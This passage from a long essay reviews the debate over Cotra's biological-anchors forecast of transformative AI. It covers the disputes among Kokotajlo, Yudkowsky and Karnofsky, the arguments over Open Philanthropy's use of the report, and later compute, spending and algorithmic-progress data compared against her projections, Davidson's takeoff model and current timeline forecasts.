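The commenter who had written about different paths agreed that a full simulation of evolution would set an upper bound if it captured enough detail, but thought it would take so much computation that the bound made no practical difference to timelines. The commenter also thought the report needed a great many assumptions to reach weak conclusions. They had already changed their mind because of the GPT models, and learned nothing from the report.

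The reply was that the evolution anchor alone implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. On the projections described earlier, the anchor's median estimate is still slightly too expensive in 2100, so the chance should be a little below 50%. That is high enough to matter to someone who had assumed 1% or 2%, but it doesn't help someone choose between 2030 and 2050. Karnofsky had the more skeptical reader in mind, while Yudkowsky was writing for people who already took AI seriously and kept telling him to move his dates towards Cotra's.

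### A neutral framework or a persuasive one?

Kokotajlo made the strongest claim for the framework in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*. He called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and said that the model "doesn't actually assume anything", or perhaps only a few very plausible things. He thought people should adapt the model to their own beliefs and derive their dates from that, rather than average its result with those of other methods.

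He gave the example of someone who thinks data is the bottleneck. That person can assign a high probability to enormous compute requirements, then replace Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with an estimate of how quickly developers will gather better data. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply gave a simpler version. Cotra reserved 10% for requirements above every anchor, and the commenter read about half of this as allowing for a severe shortage of data. A reader who thinks 25% is more realistic than about 5% can change the spreadsheet. If the extra 20 points come proportionally from the anchors, the probability that a transformative model is affordable by 2050 falls from 47% to about 37%.

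Kokotajlo is largely right about the framework's structure. If the requirement can be any number, it is almost true by definition that a model becomes affordable when the available compute exceeds the requirement. But because the structure fits nearly every belief, it predicts very little by itself. The dates come from the anchors, their weights and the growth rates, which all involve substantial assumptions. The structure also suits some beliefs better than others. For example, the lack of a dataset is hard to express in FLOP, and a project that finally obtains one may see its requirement drop suddenly instead of falling by a steady percentage each year.

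Kokotajlo also compared Cotra's model to climate scientists' models, while Karnofsky contrasted it with them. In Kokotajlo's approach, users add to the model until it includes everything they think matters. Karnofsky uses the model as Cotra published it and accounts for the missing factors by informal judgement.

Yudkowsky thought that laying out so many possibilities made the problem worse, because readers who see several alternative calculations and a long list of caveats will probably trust the result more, when they ought to discard it. He illustrated this with a joke law he had invented: the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the cleverest people have an IQ of 190 and someone guesses that destroying the world now takes 200, the law implies that the danger begins in 15 years. But the 200 is invented, and combining several invented figures with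 wide error bars wouldn't make the date any better.

The example fits the weights on the anchors better than it fits the rest of the model. Researchers have measured synapses, scaling laws and chip prices, but nobody has any evidence about the IQ needed to destroy the world. However, there was very little evidence about horizon length, which changes the neural network requirement by seven orders of magnitude.

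Yudkowsky's preferred answer was "I don't know", along with a policy that doesn't depend on more than two years' warning. Funders still have to divide their money between preparing for near dates and preparing for distant ones, and any division implies some view of how likely those dates are. Yudkowsky declined to name a median date, but acknowledged that his own behaviour implied one well before 2050.

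### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's use of the report

The argument restarted on 20 December 2025, when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked people to check his view of how Open Philanthropy had used such forecasts. He believed that the organisation and the effective altruism movement around it had allocated money based on mistaken timelines and had promoted them over better ones. His main example was Cotra's median of 30 years. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that her report represented the organisation's view, and that this kind of view would govern funding for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

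He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding, or had received the organisation's public backing, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Private disagreement among staff wouldn't count, and neither would public statements that allowed a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, which he considered part of the harm. He compared those statements to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, just as the passengers start looking for the lifeboats.

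That example is aimed at the kind of statement Karnofsky recommended. "At least 10% by 2036" was meant to persuade sceptics to take AI seriously, but people who already think AI is urgent may conclude from it that they can wait.

Several replies disputed that the median forecast had determined Open Philanthropy's spending. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who described the organisation's decisions in detail, thought that most of its AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky attributed to it. Many staff held such views, and staff also believed that money could achieve more if AI came early. Another commenter had helped Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson build a model of how quickly AI could speed up its own development. Davidson published the model two months after ChatGPT appeared, but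 the commenter said that its basic argument had existed since at least December 2021.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, wrote that people around Open Philanthropy had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did, and that close advisers had talked of 10 to 20 years. Toby Ord, another philosopher, described an exercise he ran in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The eight participants' median dates for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of those medians was 2034. Ord's figures directly contradict the claim about Oxford, but the institute was separate from Open Philanthropy and didn't decide its grants.

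Other recollections supported Yudkowsky. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that openness would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If so, Cotra's later dates could have dominated public discussion while people near the organisation privately expected AI sooner. A critic in the same thread complained that Open Philanthropy had held a contest for arguments that might change its views on AI and had given all the prize money to entries arguing for longer timelines and lower risk.

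The two sides also disagreed about how hard Open Philanthropy had promoted the report. Karnofsky had pointed out in 2021 that it was posted on a forum as a draft for comment, was still a set of Google documents, and never had a publicity campaign. Astral Codex Ten remarked that the supposedly informal report was in some ways quite formal, since it ran to 169 pages and was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, told Yudkowsky that he was overstating his case but was "directionally correct" about how their beliefs had differed. Cotton-Barratt had seen the report as an honest attempt to make the reasoning public, and thought it a secondary problem that the work came from inside a big funder. Yudkowsky answered that people can be earnest and still end up with beliefs that suit their funders and friends.

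Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Direct Approach, disagreed that Cotra's dates were wrong. Her median was for AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold, a far more demanding standard than many definitions of AGI. Barnett thought about 2050 was still a reasonable date for AI that meets this standard, and his own median was around 2045.

Almost all of this evidence is memories and impressions. Nobody in the exchange listed the grants by the timelines they assumed, which would be the most direct test of Yudkowsky's claim about funding. The replies make it unlikely that Open Philanthropy simply planned for 2050, but they are a weaker answer to his complaint about publicity, because the median was the figure most outsiders saw.

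## How have the inputs and the bounds fared since 2020?

Cotra's projection for the largest training run of 2025 was close. She expected a leading company to spend $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which the AI company xAI released in 2025. Developers often keep such figures private, so there may have been a larger run.

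Her projection for algorithms was much too slow. The table compares her inputs with later measurements.

| Input | Cotra's 2020 projection | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Yearly growth in spending on one run | 4 times until 2025, then 1.3 to 1.4 times | 3.5 times |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.5 times since 2023 |
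| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 times | About 3 times |

The spending and price measurements come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. The figure for algorithms is also Epoch AI's, as cited in John Crox's 2025 review, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*.

### Spending, prices and run length

The near match for 2025 is partly due to errors that cancelled out. Cotra decided in 2022 that she had underestimated FLOP per dollar by a factor of nearly ten. At her corrected price, $1 billion would have bought about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times what Grok 4 used. Single training runs may have cost less than she expected. A comment on Crox's review cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train.

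Compute has become cheaper slightly faster than Cotra projected. Chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, whereas she projected a doubling every 2.5 years. But performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so this short trend is weak evidence about the long-run rate.

Cotra's spending figure is the price of a whole training run at an hourly rate, so it already includes the run's length. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that she ignored length, which has also increased, but adding a separate factor for it to her model would count it twice. Epoch AI measure the increase using 38 models released since 2020. Length does matter if a forecast starts from the number of chips a company owns, because the same chips do twice as much computation in twice the time.

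Cotra expected spending to grow much more slowly after 2025, but company budgets don't yet show a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 analysis that found Anthropic's compute spending was quadrupling every year and OpenAI's was tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These are company totals, and a single training run may account for only a small part of them. If GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, that was about 6% of the $7 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on compute in 2024.

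Spending on single runs can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, it would pass Cotra's cap of 1% of American GDP in about 2030. Crox also thinks the current pace can last only until around then. Chip supply is another constraint. The compute used in the largest runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of new chips would double every year.

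### How fast did effective compute grow?

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. According to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten retrospective, it actually grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold.

He gets 10.7 by multiplying growth in physical compute, 3.6, by growth in algorithmic efficiency, 3.0. He credits the comparison to Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. Crox's result was higher, about 12, because it put growth in physical compute at 4 to 5. Epoch AI's current figure for physical compute is 5, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Multiplying 5 by 3.0 would give 15.

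The 3.6 for expected growth is probably a slip, since Alexander gives the same number for measured growth in physical compute. Crox puts the assumption in Davidson's model at about 2.5, and Cotra's growth rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.3. She projected much faster growth for 2020 to 2025, about sevenfold a year, because she expected a surge in spending.

Her forecasts for the years up to 2025 were roughly right about physical compute but badly wrong about algorithms. If recent trends continue for a few more years, she will also have been about as wrong about spending as about algorithms.

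### Why the image classifier was a poor guide

Cotra based her forecast on AlexNet, an image classifier. The compute needed to match its performance had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She lowered that factor to between 1.2 and 1.4 for more general abilities. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between her forecast and a threefold yearly gain. The rest comes from the difference between AlexNet and the language models that Epoch AI studied.

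Alexander attributes this difference to the difficulty of the task. By 2020, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. The hardest tasks still left much more room for improvement. He writes that later research found the apparent rate of progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Epoch AI report a similar pattern in the price of running language models, which fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Those prices are for running models rather than training them, but they show how misleading a single benchmark can be.

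Cotra had few studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. In the comments on his essay, Alexander says the one she used was the only one available at the time. That is slightly too strong, because she also cited Katja Grace's 2013 survey, but Grace had written most of it before the deep learning boom.

Epoch AI's threefold figure is uncertain too. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) argues for a far higher rate of "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a level of performance that somebody has already reached. At 60-fold a year, the requirement would halve every two months. The estimate omits many proprietary models because their training compute isn't well known, and a few large models, such as Grok 3, can distort it. Its author thinks the omissions probably make the estimate too low, and notes that progress also looks fast in groups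 without the outliers. Even so, catching up may be much easier than advancing the frontier, because followers can copy the leaders' methods and learn from their models' outputs.

Crox raises a more basic problem with effective compute, which assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. He suggests that the relationship might be closer to compute raised to a power that depends on the algorithm. For example, if a new algorithm made C operations worth C^1.05, it would multiply the value of compute by 10 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 20 for a run of 10²⁶. If progress works like this, some of the measured gain in algorithms comes from larger training runs and would shrink if compute stopped growing.

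Researchers don't yet know which description is right. A February 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls algorithmic progress the "least understood driver of AI progress". In another listed article, on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions in that debate are shakier than most people realise.

### Today's largest run against the anchors

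Grok 4 appeared about five years after Cotra's draft, so its training compute in 2020 terms is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP multiplied by the gain from five years of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Five-year gain | 2020-equivalent FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years, a typical rate for Cotra | 4 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Requirement halves every 16 months, as for image classifiers | 13 | 7 × 10²⁷ |
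| Efficiency triples every year | 243 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |

At the last rate, Grok 4's run is about 12 times the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP, but about an eightieth of the short-horizon network's 10³¹. At the other two rates, it falls below both. A rough check comes from Crox, who puts OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, at about 10²⁷ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. If efficiency also tripled each year from 2020 to 2022, that is equivalent to about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about a tenth of Grok 4's figure at the last rate.

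The 60-fold rate would put Grok 4 at 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP, above the median for the medium-horizon network. However, that rate describes how quickly developers reach an old standard, so compounding it over five years is a poor way to estimate progress at the frontier.

In the earlier worked example, Cotra's growth rates gave the equivalent of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. If efficiency has tripled each year, developers reached that level in 2025, about five years early. Her model gives only an 8% chance that this much compute is enough for a transformative model, so the absence of one in 2025 is very weak evidence against her distribution of requirements. If physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the largest run will pass the short-horizon median in early 2027. A failure to produce transformative AI at that level would be stronger evidence, though it still wouldn't count against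 most of her distribution.

These comparisons assume that gains on language tasks carry over to whatever abilities make a model transformative. Cotra doubted this when she lowered the rate of algorithmic progress in her forecast. If she was right, 1.2 × 10²⁹ is too high.

### Cotra moves her median to 2040

Cotra shortened her timelines well before these measurements were available. In her 2022 update, she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She said the changes came more from further thought and conversations than from events.

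The most important change was a lower bar for transformative AI. She now thought that automating most machine learning research would be enough, rather than a full virtual worker, because the resulting systems could help build more capable ones. For example, if developers needed ten years to create an AI scientist, AI researchers working ten times faster could do it in one.

The lower bar also weakened Cotra's case for long training horizons, which assumed that the model had to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. A model that automates AI research could work mostly on tasks close to its training data. Programming suits this because there is a lot of public code, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code. Cotra therefore gave substantial weight to a new anchor based on scaling a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon was about one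 second, compared with a typical 32 seconds for her original short-horizon network.

She also corrected her estimate of the price of compute and expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. She had not seen much evidence that models could learn new skills efficiently, so this change had more to do with which abilities she thought were necessary than with how much compute she thought it would take to train them.

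One commenter noticed that Cotra assigned almost 4 percentage points of probability to each year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1 point to each year in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending couldn't keep growing indefinitely. If tens of billions of dollars had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s, developers would find it hard to keep increasing their budgets so quickly.

She has since moved closer still, saying in a later forum comment that her dates were within a year or two of another forecaster's. A reader's comparison with her 2020 model implies roughly a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032, though the reader cautioned that these dates were for a substantially weaker milestone than transformative AI.

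### Davidson adds AI research by AI

Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* replaced Cotra's fixed trends in hardware and software with an economic model in which progress depends on investment and research effort, and AI systems can provide some of that effort.

Davidson defines AGI as an AI system, or several working together, that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. In his model, developers build AGI by improving and scaling current machine learning methods. Open Philanthropy's page on his report says that the framework excludes new paradigms.

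The model also tracks partial automation. On Davidson's central estimates, automating 20% of tasks takes 100 times more effective compute than automating 1%, and automating all of them takes 10,000 times more than automating 20%. As AI does more of the research, software and hardware improve faster, so the remaining increase in effective compute takes less time. Investment also rises once companies recognise how valuable the systems could become.

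Crox gives about 2040 as the original model's date for AI that could automate the whole economy. Alexander gives a median of 2043, ten years earlier than his figure for Cotra. By either account, adding feedback from AI research made the forecast earlier, but not as early as the dates around 2030 that are now common.

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. The first raised the growth of effective compute towards Epoch AI's estimates. For software, he assumed that research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year and that each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings in performance. Efficiency then improves by

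2.4^1.25 ≈ 3 times a year.

The second change cut the compute required for full automation with 2022 algorithms from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development. He then used Davidson's estimates to work out how much more compute full automation would take.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
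|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox also built scenarios in which growth slows as budgets become stretched, and these give dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030. Epoch AI's numbers alone give late 2034, although Alexander presents 2030 as the result of putting them into the model. The rest of the change depends on the lower requirement, which Crox calls the more debatable of the two. He acknowledges that the 2.5% is hard to support with data, and that 0.25% or 15% would substantially change the result.

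In his most aggressive scenario, AI could do every task by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including two at the top of its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the institute's standard for employees. This makes that scenario very unlikely, but it doesn't count against a date of 2030.

There are early signs of the feedback that Davidson modelled. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress if their work is hard to divide and recombine. If so, Davidson's model could overstate how quickly progress accelerates near full automation.

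### One wrong number or a flawed method?

Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was sound but that one bad input, her estimate of algorithmic progress, ruined its forecast. He was surprised by how well the framework held up. Extra compute did produce better AI, researchers could express improvements in algorithms as a multiple of compute, and no new paradigm made the calculation irrelevant. He thinks correcting that estimate alone would have brought her dates very close to current expectations.

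The worked example with a 10³⁴ FLOP requirement tests that claim. With Cotra's growth rates, the run becomes affordable in 2044. If efficiency instead triples every year from 2020 and the other assumptions stay the same, it becomes affordable in 2032, which supports Alexander.

But Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve. For the medium-horizon network, whose median is closest to this requirement, her limit was about three orders of magnitude. At a threefold yearly rate, algorithms reach that limit in 2026. After that, only more spending and better hardware can make the run affordable, which happens in 2043, just one year earlier than before. Correcting the rate would therefore have helped very little unless she had also raised the limit. Her limit for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors was only about a hundredfold, which five years of tripling efficiency would already have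 exceeded.

Alexander also argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, leaving an average close to the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. That helps explain why the median was stable. But he confuses METR's time horizon with the effective horizon length when he rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems already complete tasks that take people hours.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a February 2026 reply, says the method itself was at fault. It compares the report to a Fermi estimate, which combines several rough guesses. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two, in random directions, the final answer will typically be off by a factor of four or five, which is often good enough. But if the forecaster badly misunderstands one step, reasonable guesses at the other four won't help.

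The reply also objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging reduces noise when several methods measure the same thing, but Cotra's anchors are rival accounts of what determines the requirement. Weighting them makes sense only if the process that produced them is reliable. The reply treats the evolution anchor as a warning sign, because most of its computation happens in nematodes, which seem to have little to do with how humans evolved. It compares Cotra to an economist whose forecast for next year includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance that aliens arrive. Even if the two extremes cancelled out, a prime minister would be right to distrust the middle of the forecast.

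This criticism is stronger against the median than against the upper bound. Including many irrelevant worms only makes the evolution anchor a more generous upper bound. But the essay's objection about poorly understood steps does apply to the bound's main premise, that a giant training run would work.

The reply also disputes Alexander's claim that no major shift had occurred. In 2024, developers began to get large gains from increasing test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering a question. Each GPT model had typically used about a hundred times more training compute than the one before, but the essay estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, or only a little more. Cotra's model was based on training compute and had no term for this shift.

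A commenter on the reply partly defended her. They thought test-time compute had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but that running models for longer soon costs more than hiring people. An August 2025 article by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, listed by Epoch AI, found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, on at least some benchmarks. The shift to reasoning models is therefore hard to dismiss as too small to matter. But it brought progress forward without replacing deep learning, so it supports Yudkowsky's expectation of a new paradigm less strongly than the reply suggests.

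Another commenter described working in 2015 on a forecast of the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years later. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so they published a flowchart of possible developments instead of a number. The commenter thought Cotra's analysis would have been valuable in private but that she should not have published an estimate with so many caveats.

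A more suspicious commenter on Alexander's essay thought social pressure might have determined the answer, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter pointed out that in her 2022 update, Cotra found several ways to shorten the forecast without simply raising that rate. Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom over the input that mattered most. The update shows that the model left plenty of room for judgement, but it can't show that anyone used that room to reach a preferred result.

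### Current forecasts and Karnofsky's ranges

Both sides of this argument judge Cotra's median by what informed people now expect. Alexander says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and the reply declares Yudkowsky the winner. Transformative AI has not arrived, so neither side can check a forecast against the actual date.

Karnofsky found probabilities from 10% up to 40–50% defensible for transformative AI by 2036. The table compares the top of that range with several later forecasts, each of a somewhat different event.

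| Forecast | Event | Date | Above 50% by 2036? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI, probably through automated AI research | Median 2040 | No, 35% |
| Cotra, later comment | A weaker milestone than transformative AI | Median about 2031 or 2032 | Yes, for that milestone |
| Crox, 2025 | AI that could do all the work people did in 2020 at competitive cost, after up to a year of adaptation | Average of scenarios 2030 | Yes |
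| Barnett, 2025 | AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold | Median about 2045 | No |

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also expects early dates. One of its forecasters had a median of 2033 for AGI in July 2025, after moving between 2031 and 2032 in the previous months. In a 2026 update, the group reported slightly shorter timelines. Its model forecasts an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's original version used METR's time horizons to set the compute required, so it did not need a brain-based estimate.

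Toby Ord predicts that progress will slow appreciably from 2027. He argues that many recent gains came from letting models reason for longer, which makes them more expensive to run, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers a computer can check. According to Alexander, people who expect AGI after the 2040s mostly think current methods will fail.

A forecast of AGI by 2033 exceeds Karnofsky's upper bound for 2036 only if transformative AI follows AGI within about three years. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* suggests a naive median of ten years for AI to spread through the economy. Personal computers took about 20, and AI has spread faster so far. With a ten-year delay, AGI in 2033 would transform the economy in about 2043, and the probability of transformative AI by 2036 could easily fall within Karnofsky's range. AI might shorten the delay by speeding up its own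 adoption. The delay matters less under Cotra's definition, which assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable.

The measured trends do weaken one of Karnofsky's reasons for the ceiling. He doubted that developers could afford long-horizon training by 2036. Suppose the largest run reaches 10³⁰ FLOP by then, about where Crox thinks a shortage of data could stop further growth. If algorithms improve threefold a year for 16 years, that run is equivalent to

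10³⁰ × 3¹⁶ ≈ 4 × 10³⁷ FLOP

in 2020 terms, close to the long-horizon median of 10³⁸. If algorithms stop at Cotra's ceiling of four orders of magnitude for that anchor, the equivalent is only 10³⁴.

On her distribution, the chance that a transformative model is affordable by 2036 would be roughly 65% in the first case and 40% in the second, compared with 18% in her original forecast. If there is an even chance that everything else is ready, training one giant model contributes 20 to 33 percentage points, up from 9. Karnofsky's lower limit of 10% now looks too low for someone who accepts both the framework and these trends. His upper limit of 50% is less clearly wrong, because going above it still requires believing that either an affordable run or a cheaper route would probably succeed by 2036.

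Opinion has therefore shifted, but the bound has not failed. If transformative AI arrives before 2036, that won't by itself refute a forecast that gave it a 40% chance. Forecasts of early arrival are also consistent with a soft upper bound. The bound would be in doubt if developers could afford the largest plausible training runs, had many years to make them work, and still didn't produce transformative AI.

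Karnofsky's argument for 2060 has become stronger. Under Cotra's original trends, developers would have had only about two years before 2060 to experiment with the long-horizon training run. If algorithms keep improving at anything like the measured rate, developers could have more than 20 years. Someone who still puts the probability near Karnofsky's lower limit of 25% would have to expect progress to stall soon, or doubt that the training would work even with decades to improve it.
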